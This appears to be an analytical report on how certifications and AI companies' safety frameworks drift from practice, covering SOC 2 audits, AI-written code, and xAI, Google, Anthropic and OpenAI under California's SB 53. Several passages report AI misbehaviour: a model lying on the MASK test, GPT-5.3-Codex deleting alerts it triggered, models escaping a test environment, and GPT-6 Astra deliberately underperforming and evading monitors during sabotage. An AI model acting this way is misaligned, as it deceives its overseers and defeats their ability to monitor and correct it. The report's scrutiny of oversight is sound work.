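In February 2026, weeks before DeepDelver's post, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* warned about the volume of SOC reports that firms were signing within days or weeks. In April, the journal's *SOC engagements* addressed contracts between auditors and compliance platforms, and advised auditors to be wary of any arrangement that limits their power to set the scope, obtain evidence or report problems.

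The AICPA has also given new guidance to peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers should treat a firm's SOC 2 examinations as failing professional standards if the examinations ignore each client's particular risks, so that they have identical reports, sample sizes and tests. The guidance is general and not a finding about Delve's auditors, but it is aimed at the pattern DeepDelver described.

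In October the AICPA proposed an update to the Trust Services Criteria. Better criteria would not stop an auditor from signing without testing, so the peer reviews seem more likely to matter. But they also depend on accountants checking other accountants, in a market where the company being examined pays for the report.

### Certified plants that did not follow the standard

A certificate can mislead even when nobody has faked anything. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires procedures such as setting targets and training staff, but it does not set pollution limits for plants. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that some certified facilities used the standard in their daily work while others did much less. The facilities that implemented it thoroughly had better environmental performance.

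Well-run plants may be better at both following standards and reducing pollution, so the standard may not be the only cause of the reduction. Either way, a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell which certified plants follow the standard. A study that compares certified companies with uncertified ones could also find a small average effect even if the standard works well for those who follow it. The same could be true of SOC 2, where a company that tightened its security and one that accepted every template might hold similar reports.

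### Controls that AI models leave out of code

A company can also omit a control unintentionally. Programmers now give much of their work to AI models, which can produce working programs that lack the controls in the company's security policy. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), published by Vanta, tested this with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

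Each model did four programming tasks twice. The first request did not mention security. The second repeated it with one added sentence, which described the data as sensitive and the software as subject to SOC 2. The researchers scored the 24 results against lists of 12 to 15 yes-or-no items, each linked to a SOC 2 criterion.

| Task | Controls present when the request did not mention security | Controls present after one sentence about SOC 2 |
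|---|---|---|
| Tool for uploading files to Amazon's cloud storage | 47–50% | 87–100% |
| Program that accepts documents with names and email addresses | 50–75% | 92–100% |
| Set-up for a cloud database | 77–88% | 100% |
| Login service | 79–86% | 86–89% |

The models tended to include controls that are a normal part of writing such code. For example, they protected stored passwords without being asked, but left out file-access logs and rules for deleting old files. With the extra sentence, they included most of the missing controls, so they were evidently capable of writing them.

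The sentence helped least with the login service. None of the login services, with or without the sentence, included a way to close the accounts of people who leave. A company using one could find a departed contractor's account in its quarterly access review but have no built-in way to close it.

Two of the programs for accepting documents were dangerous as well as incomplete. Both let anyone download other people's files, and one exposed a debugging tool that an attacker could use to run commands on the server. The researchers found these flaws only after expanding their original list of dangerous practices. Neither flaw appeared in the versions written with the SOC 2 sentence.

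Companies often check code with software that searches for particular text patterns, and the study found this method unreliable too. A simple checker disagreed with a more careful AI grader on 27 of 216 judgements, usually because it failed code that was fine. It also passed a database set-up that, outside production, would delete the database without keeping a final copy. A dashboard built on such a checker could therefore show a control as present when it is not.

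The percentages are less precise than they look. SOC 2 has no official checklist for code, so the scores depend on Vanta's own list. The researchers ran each combination only once, and the models worked in empty folders, without a company's existing code to imitate. Sometimes the cloud provider supplies a control that the code lacks. Amazon has encrypted new files by default since 2023 and now blocks public access to new storage. Counting those two protections would raise the 47% in the first row to 60%. Vanta sells compliance software, which gives it a reason to look for gaps, but it has published all 24 programs and their scores.

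The researchers suggest giving models a standing file of instructions that names each control, but they have not yet tested this. They think a stronger remedy would be to build the controls into the tools, so that new storage is private, encrypted and logged unless someone changes it.

### Controls without the paperwork

The opposite gap also occurs. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos et al., 2026) describes how Clone Systems, a security company in Cyprus, prepared one of its products for the Act. The product watches customers' computers for attacks and uses a language model to choose some of its responses. The Act will require Clone Systems to document the product's risks and security measures, with most requirements applying from December 2027.

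Six engineers identified 30 risks and linked them to 65 controls. Most of the gaps they found were in the documents for controls that were already running. Nobody had approved the policy, filed the evidence where an assessor could find it, or written down how quickly staff had to respond. An assessor who looked only at the paperwork would have judged the product less secure than it was. Templates are a sensible remedy for these gaps because a standard policy can accurately describe a control that already works.

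Three of the paper's five authors work for Clone Systems, and no outside auditor had confirmed that the controls worked. The evidence also comes from a single product made by a company that specialises in security, so the same gap may be less common elsewhere.

Some of the missing paperwork mattered in practice. The Act gives manufacturers 24 hours to send an early warning when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The team rehearsed this with an invented flaw and finished well within the limit, but found that only one person had an account on the reporting website, there was no draft message for customers, and nobody had written down who should give legal approval. If the account holder had been away during a real attack, the company could have missed the deadline even with every technical control working. The team fixed all three problems that week.

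## Safety frameworks at xAI, Google and Anthropic

The developers of the most advanced AI models write their own rules in a safety framework, test their own models against those rules and decide for themselves whether to release a model. They mostly do without outside examiners like the accountants who check a company's security against criteria written by a professional body. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues that this arrangement is already failing. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) sets out the group's accusations that xAI ignored its rules, Google evaded them and Anthropic rewrote them.

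### What companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies signed the pledges in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed at first, according to Longterm Wiki, and others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to assess its models' risks before and during deployment, and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

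The pledges carry no penalties, and each company chooses its own thresholds. Tech Monitor quoted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the pledges but said regulation would have to accompany them. Anthropic already had a framework, and Google had published its first one four days before the announcement. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had none, but Fortune (2025) reported that it was among the companies that signed.

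### From threshold to safeguard

A framework starts with a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the developer promises to add safeguards. For example, the threshold might be that the model gives someone with only basic training in biology substantial help in making a dangerous virus. The developer then needs an evaluation that can detect this, such as a set of questions about failed laboratory procedures, or a trial in which some novices use the model and others use only a search engine.

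If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must have specific safeguards ready, such as a filter that blocks such requests and stronger protection for the model's weights. The framework should also cover what happens if the filter is not ready. A strict framework requires the developer to delay the release or stop training until it is. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows the same general pattern, and Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

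The later steps depend on the evaluation. If it fails to bring out an ability the model has, the developer can release the model without the filter and believe in good faith that it followed its framework. The delay is the most expensive step, because competitors can keep selling similar models in the meantime. Several companies have since weakened that step.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) appeared in February 2025 with placeholders where its limits should have been. For lying, the limit was "<X%", with "<50%" as an example. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it placed no restrictions on anything xAI was selling or building at the time. xAI promised an updated version within three months and missed that deadline, as Dataconomy reported. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report.

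On 20 August xAI published a report on Grok 4 and the finished *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK had to be below 50%.

The finished framework was less strict than the draft in some respects. The draft gave example limits for six public tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, but the August framework set no limits for any of them. Grok 4 scored above all six example limits when xAI tested it with its safeguards removed. However, the draft didn't specify whether safeguards should be on during testing, and a model that refuses to answer gets a low score, so these results don't prove that xAI dropped the limits so that Grok 4 would pass. xAI also left out the draft's statement that safeguards are adequate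 only if a model's results are within the stated thresholds.

MASK tests whether a model will contradict what it believes when it has a reason to. For example, testers might have the model speak for a company that wants to hide a product recall, then have a customer ask about the recall. In a separate conversation they ask the model neutrally about the same fact. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a set of 1,000 questions and a rate that works like this:

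dishonesty rate = questions where the model contradicts its own consistent belief ÷ all questions

A higher score is therefore worse. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, lists 71.9 as the model's dishonesty rate and notes that this is higher than Grok 4's. Reading 71.9% as an honesty rate would wrongly suggest that the model passed comfortably. Gallagher makes this mistake about a later model, describing its 49% as an "honesty rate".

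The limit stayed in force until June 2026. The table also includes figures from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), and figures for Grok 4 Fast from *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page on Microsoft's cloud platform.

| Model | Date of xAI's report | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
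| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |

xAI never directly argued that the limit excluded Grok Code Fast 1. Its report on the model does not mention the limit. xAI wrote that the score did not "pose serious concerns" because the model was meant for programming and few people would use it as a general assistant. It suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, since that training teaches the model to answer every request without a clearly prohibited purpose.

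This is a weak defence. In the same report, xAI acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat and gave that as its reason for running the tests. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, pointed out that the limit made no exception for a model's abilities or intended use. In *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, Drew reached the same conclusion from the company's documents. Gallagher added that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a programming agent because the agent acts on a user's behalf.

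xAI had a better argument available. The August framework allowed that, for a particular type of release, the expected benefits might outweigh a risk identified by one benchmark. Relying on that clause would have meant explaining what the benefits were, and xAI did not do so in its report. When Stein-Perlman republished his criticism on AI Lab Watch a week later, he had received no reply from the company.

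The programming defence also doesn't cover Grok 4 Fast, a general-purpose model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) presents the ability to skip reasoning as a feature for customers who need quick answers, and the model scored 63% in that setting. The framework doesn't define a normal setting for a model, though xAI could argue that the limit applies only there. Grok 4.1 passed narrowly, with a score of 49%. If the test's 1,000 questions were a random sample of situations that could lead a model to lie, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, so the score is hard to distinguish from a failure.

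xAI's framework also set a limit of 1 in 20 for biology and chemistry questions, but did not say whether the limit covers attempts to trick the safeguards. In tests for the Grok 4.1 report, xAI's filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions, but 20% when the question came with text designed to trick the filter. If the limit covers such attempts, the 20% rate could breach it, although the model itself might still have refused some of the questions the filter missed.

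For Grok Code Fast 1, the MASK limit was a scaffolded control. xAI had written a rule, run the test and, to its credit, published the result. But it released the model despite that result, and its framework did not name anyone who had to stop the release. The limit may also have been a poor one. Stein-Perlman considers MASK almost irrelevant to catastrophic risks from misaligned AI, so a company could have obeyed the rule perfectly and done little to reduce those risks. In that case, means-ends decoupling would have replaced policy-practice decoupling.

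xAI kept the 50% limit when it reissued the policy in December as xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). It then removed every numerical limit from xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June. xAI now compares each risk with "risk tiers" that the document does not define, and makes an overall judgement from all the evidence. That could be a better method than relying on one benchmark. xAI also had no obvious need to escape the limit by then, since Grok 4.20 had scored 27%. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, still includes a MASK result, but readers no longer have a published limit to compare it with.

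### Google's Deep Think update

A developer can also avoid a safeguard by deciding that a model has not changed enough to need new tests. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini models for difficult scientific problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promised a new evaluation whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

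The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. Google DeepMind had published those evaluations in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations", which it said confirmed the model was safe to launch.

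A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro along with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google said the "upgraded core intelligence" behind this model had first appeared a week earlier in Deep Think. This is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's first answer. The Midas Project concluded that users had apparently had access to an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

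The clause covered any material increase in performance, regardless of its cause or the model's name. A score that nearly triples is a good reason to test again, so Google's first answer was inadequate even if Deep Think did run on Gemini 3 Pro. The higher score does not show that Deep Think had become dangerous, because ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles and does not test whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Some of the gain may also have come from Deep Think being a special mode, since it was compared with an ordinary model.

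The second answer may be a complete defence. The clause, as Gallagher quotes it, required Google to evaluate the model and did not mention publishing the results at launch. Google kept its promise, though it explained itself badly, if it tested the updated Deep Think for the risks in its framework before 12 February, but not if it tested only for ordinary problems such as offensive answers. Gallagher reports no details of the additional tests, so outsiders cannot tell which it did. The case against Google is weaker than the case against xAI, which published both its limit and a score that exceeded it.

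Google revised its framework in April 2026, adding a set of lower capability levels to track and a section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, judged the new version an improvement overall but found the governance section thin. It also noted that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

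Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the strictest of the three. Before version 3.0, it required particular safeguards once a model reached a threshold, and required Anthropic to pause if it could not provide them. The policy could affect a release without causing a pause. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

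In February 2026 version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic now promises only to consider pausing, and its decision depends partly on what competitors do. The policy still has an officer responsible for it, and it provides for outsiders to check whether Anthropic follows its procedures and to review its reports on risk. (Anthropic uses a separate, thinner document to comply with California's SB 53.)

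Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the change by arguing that the old version put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". The staff who interpreted the tests would know that if they found a model had crossed certain thresholds, the company would have to slow down at great commercial cost while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, explained the change by telling TIME that Anthropic could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

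Karnofsky's argument is about evidence as well as money, because a strict promise could make the tests it depends on less reliable. For example, two competent biologists might disagree about whether a test shows that a model can help make a virus. Under the old policy, a "yes" might cost the company months of sales, while a "no" would have no visible downside, so even honest people may lean towards "no". A company that promised less might report its models' abilities more candidly.

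The xAI case fits this account, because a threshold pressures a company to overlook scores above it only if the company expects to act on them. xAI openly published a score far above its own limit, perhaps because exceeding the limit had no consequences.

However, the pressure Karnofsky describes exists because the company that would lose the sales also interprets the test. Anthropic could have addressed this problem and kept its promise to pause by letting an independent body decide borderline cases. That body would have needed access to the model and some protection from commercial pressure. Karnofsky's argument also supports a conclusion that suited his employer, and he gives no example of a judgement that the pressure distorted.

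It is harder to answer Kaplan's point that if one careful company pauses and less careful ones do not, the world may end up with the same dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards. Anthropic could then keep its promise without making anyone safer, which would be means-ends decoupling. But every company can use the same reasoning, and if each will pause only when the others do, none of them has to pause first.

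Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced returns, even at a company that sincerely cared about safety.

### The study behind the July 2026 news

In July 2026 several news outlets reported that AI companies had weakened their safety commitments. The reports were based on the summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The coverage included WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

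The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged those results to get each company's overall score.

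Anthropic scored highest, at 2.66 on a scale where a C+ is 2.3 and a B is 3.0. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, and xAI 0.65, a failing grade. The finding that made headlines was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a dangerous level. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

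This finding is about the companies' promises. The study did not measure whether their safety work became worse, and several companies published fuller frameworks during the same period. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it could not verify companies' claims and that poor disclosure is hard to tell apart from poor practice. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they scored the White House pledges.

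Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. This is a reason for caution about the grades, which depend on the graders' judgement. It matters less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a framework.

The experts also criticised the thresholds that remain. Few are numerical, so outsiders often cannot tell what test result would trigger a safeguard. The institute could not identify any body within Google DeepMind that could halt a release independently of senior executives. It described xAI's thresholds as "effectively non-binding" because no procedure linked a breach to a decision about deployment. The evidence for that judgement predates the June framework, in which xAI dropped the numbers.

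### Whether lowering a promise closes the gap

Organizations can recouple policy and practice by improving the practice, as the chemical industry eventually did with Responsible Care, or by weakening the policy to match it. Weakening the policy ends the decoupling in a literal sense, but it doesn't require better practice. Under xAI's current framework, the company could release another model that lied on 71.9% of the MASK questions, as Grok Code Fast 1 did, without exceeding any published limit.

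The effect of removing a promise depends on whether it had influenced anyone's behaviour. xAI's limit had not stopped the release of Grok Code Fast 1, so removing it probably reduced protection very little. Outsiders mainly lost the standard that had let them notice the breach. Whatever xAI's reasons for the change, this is the clearest of the three cases in which a company removed evidence of decoupling without fixing the decoupling itself.

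Anthropic may have given up more when it weakened its promise to pause. Nobody knows whether it would have kept the promise, because it never had to. But such a promise can be useful before anyone invokes it. A team that expects a late safeguard to delay a release has a strong reason to finish it on time, and managers have a reason to fund it. If that incentive was working, Anthropic weakened a real control. The pressure to avoid a pause may also have distorted judgements about what the models could do, in which case weakening the promise may have improved the evidence. Both effects are plausible, and they could have occurred together.

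If Karnofsky's account is right, Anthropic should now be more willing to declare that a model has a dangerous ability when test results are unclear. To test this, an outsider would need to compare close decisions from before and after February 2026 using the underlying results, since newer models are more capable and would cross more thresholds anyway. Anthropic's plan for outside reviews of its risk reports makes this comparison more feasible, provided the reviewers see the unclear cases.

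How a company weakens its commitments also matters. Anthropic came close to admitting that its old policy did not work. Meyer and Rowan would have expected it to lose its legitimacy as a result, but the damage was modest. The experts criticised it sharply, yet it kept first place in the index with the same overall grade as in the previous edition. Its explanation gave critics something specific to dispute, whereas xAI did not explain in its new framework why it removed the numbers.

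Someone who judged xAI only by its current framework would not see that the company had broken an earlier limit. They would have to read the August 2025 version alongside the report on Grok Code Fast 1. A company may still have good reasons to abandon a bad threshold, and a rule against any weakening would discourage companies from making ambitious promises.

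## OpenAI and Anthropic under California's safety law

When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025 despite its own limit on lying, no California law required the company to follow its safety framework. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required this since January 2026. It is the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In February 2026 and again in September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI maintains that it complies.

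### Rules that the company writes for itself

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, such as a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

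With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of the risk assessments it did under its framework and their results. It can include this summary in the system card, the report that accompanies a model. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

The law excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. It has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, so a company that sincerely misreads its own rules can still break the law.

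SB 53 leaves the content of those rules almost entirely to the company. It lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the risks of using a model internally, but it sets no level for any threshold and requires no particular safeguard. Suppose one developer promises to delay a release if its filter misses more than 1% of requests for help with making a virus, and another promises to review its test results and take "appropriate measures". If both filters miss 2%, the Attorney General has a clear case against the first developer and hardly any against the second, even though their products are equally risky.

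Developers can also weaken their frameworks at any time, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Gallagher puts OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion, so the maximum fine for one violation is equivalent to about 14 cents for someone with $100,000. New York City's law on hiring software counts each day of unlawful use as a separate violation, but SB 53 has no such rule. A public finding that a company broke its safety promises might well cost it more than the fine.

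### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit hackers, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

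OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what the company must do after giving this rating, which includes requiring "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and internal deployment means use inside OpenAI.

The concern is that a model with strong hacking skills could disable the systems meant to monitor it. In one simulated attack, GPT-5.3-Codex found a key in a log, used it to get into the system that stored security alerts, and deleted the alerts it had triggered. The testers had asked it to carry out an attack, so this is evidence of ability, not of bad intentions.

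According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project argued that the High rating triggered the clause and that OpenAI did not appear to have the required safeguards. OpenAI replied that the clause applies only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in substitute tests and that its internal experts agreed. But the company conceded in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that a High rating was enough.

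The clause covers only large-scale use inside OpenAI, so releasing the model to the public could not by itself have broken it. The system card doesn't include the number of employees who used the model, but it describes a "large-scale" system for monitoring internal use of Codex, which suggests the number was not small.

### Testing both readings against the text

In the framework's table for the rating, the words "in conjunction with" appear in the column that explains the risk. The column that lists the required safeguards has no condition about autonomy, so a literal reading of the table supports the Midas Project.

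OpenAI's best argument is that the table's two columns should be read together. The risk column describes two dangers: criminals could launch more attacks, and a model could bypass OpenAI's own safeguards. Safeguards against misalignment address only the second, which the table links to autonomy. If a model cannot act alone for long enough to cause that harm, there is little point in requiring safeguards against misalignment.

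The framework's separate table on long-range autonomy makes this reading less plausible. The table calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has long-range autonomy and is rated High in any category. The cybersecurity clause would add little to this if it also depended on autonomy. The overlap is not conclusive, however, because OpenAI labelled the table's entries "potential" responses.

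The appendix that the clause cites is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists five ways to meet the standard for misalignment safeguards, one of which is to show that the model lacks autonomous capability. If the requirement applied only to models with that capability, no model could satisfy it this way.

The two readings differ over what OpenAI must do when nobody knows how autonomous a model is. The Midas Project's reading requires OpenAI to show that the model lacks autonomy, or meet the standard in another way, before using it widely, while OpenAI's reading requires the safeguards only once it has evidence of autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks.

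OpenAI treated five months of monitoring its internally deployed models as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. But OpenAI checked the model's actions only after they had happened, and it wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI had probably not met the standard through either monitoring or proof that the model lacked autonomy. It might still have done so another way, such as by limiting what the model could access.

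The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy was mixed. Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it kept making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project noted that OpenAI's previous model, though less advanced, had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. However, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability. It was less cautious about autonomy, even though its tests for autonomy were weaker.

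Several observers, including Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected OpenAI's claim of ambiguity. But Zach Stein-Perlman had pointed out the ambiguity ten months before the accusation. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he wrote that a High cyber rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards and that the framework was "unclear" about the role of autonomy. He also called OpenAI "very untrustworthy" on safety, so he was unlikely to be making excuses for the company.

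The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, mainly because of the appendix. A court might still find that OpenAI made an honest mistake. That finding could protect the company from a claim that it misled the public about its compliance, especially since it disclosed the problem in the system card. An honest mistake would be a weaker defence to a claim that OpenAI did not follow its framework.

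In February, OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning clearer in future versions of the framework. In July, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards. As of 18 August, OpenAI was still planning to revise the framework, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

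By then a stricter rule in the framework had become relevant. If a model reaches "Critical", the highest level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. It kept many tasks involving Astra paused but let others continue under new security controls. If those controls count as the specified safeguards, OpenAI may have followed the rule. The 2025 framework does not define a Critical standard, so outsiders have nothing to compare the controls with.

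### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that it designates as its framework under SB 53. The document covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over a model. For most of these risks, it defines three tiers, with tier 3 the most dangerous.

The Midas Project says that OpenAI has not used these tiers in its system cards. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, its full release in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counts at least three violations of SB 53.

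OpenAI did publish ratings under its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity. The two frameworks define some levels in almost the same words, so a reader can convert some of the ratings into tiers:

| Risk | What the Frontier Governance Framework sets out | Tier published, according to the Midas Project | Closest published rating |
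|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three tiers | None | GPT-5.6: High, equivalent to tier 2. Astra: Critical, equivalent to tier 3 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Three tiers | None | GPT-5.6: High for biology and chemistry, equivalent to tier 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | No defined tiers | None | None, since the Preparedness Framework does not cover it |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" | None | GPT-5.6: below High for AI self-improvement, which is only part of this risk |

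For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, published ratings can mostly stand in for the missing tiers. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI had not defined any tiers to assign. The omission matters most for loss of control, because no published rating can stand in for that tier.

The Astra system card does contain evidence on this risk. In tests where OpenAI asked the model to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught, and could sometimes evade the monitors while carrying out sabotage. A model belongs in tier 2 if it can "reliably" evade detection and works about as well as an expert on long, complex tasks. Perhaps "sometimes" falls short of "reliably", which would put Astra in tier 1, but readers can't confirm this because OpenAI published the findings without assigning a tier.

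It is less clear that OpenAI broke a promise. The Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and to publishing details of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting". It does not explicitly promise to publish a tier for every model. SB 53 goes further and requires a summary of the results of each assessment done under the framework. If OpenAI assigned Astra a tier for loss of control, that tier looks like a result it should have published. If it assigned none, it would have to argue that assigning one was not appropriate or practicable, which would be difficult only weeks after its own models had broken out of a test environment.

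OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with specific legal requirements. This explains why the system cards use the older ratings, but not what happened to the tier for loss of control.

Publishing the tiers might not have made the models any safer. Nolan and Forlini write that OpenAI committed to different safeguards for each tier, but the framework's tables contain only descriptions and examples. Its general rule is that OpenAI will not release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, which the company sets itself. If OpenAI had put Astra in tier 2 for loss of control, the framework would not have automatically required any particular safeguard.

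### One document for the law, another for practice

Anthropic had already separated its legal framework from its voluntary one. According to Gallagher, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but just before the law took effect it published a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The Responsible Scaling Policy is much more detailed, but the law does not oblige Anthropic to follow it.

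Gallagher argues that Anthropic used the law as an opportunity to minimise its commitments, and that less careful companies will do the same. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed its compliance framework, because the framework is so easy to comply with. This would be a case of means-ends decoupling if compliance does little to reduce the risk.

OpenAI's two documents may have a similar effect. When it announced the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the document focused on "specific regulatory obligations", while the Preparedness Framework also covered practices the law does not require. If the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose now, the company could argue that the disputed clause is no longer part of its legal framework. The argument might fail, because the newer document says that the two frameworks together describe OpenAI's practices.

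There is a reasonable case for keeping the documents separate. If every detailed promise could lead to a lawsuit, a company's lawyers would probably remove most of the details. A voluntary policy lets safety staff publish ambitious thresholds and correct them when they turn out to be wrong. Outsiders can still use it to criticise the company, as they did when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026.

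Making that promise legally binding would also have had a limited effect. Under SB 53, Anthropic could still have removed it by publishing a new version of the policy and a justification, and Anthropic gave its reasons publicly anyway. But the Attorney General could have enforced the promise until Anthropic changed the policy. A company facing that possibility might have taken the promise more seriously or never made it.

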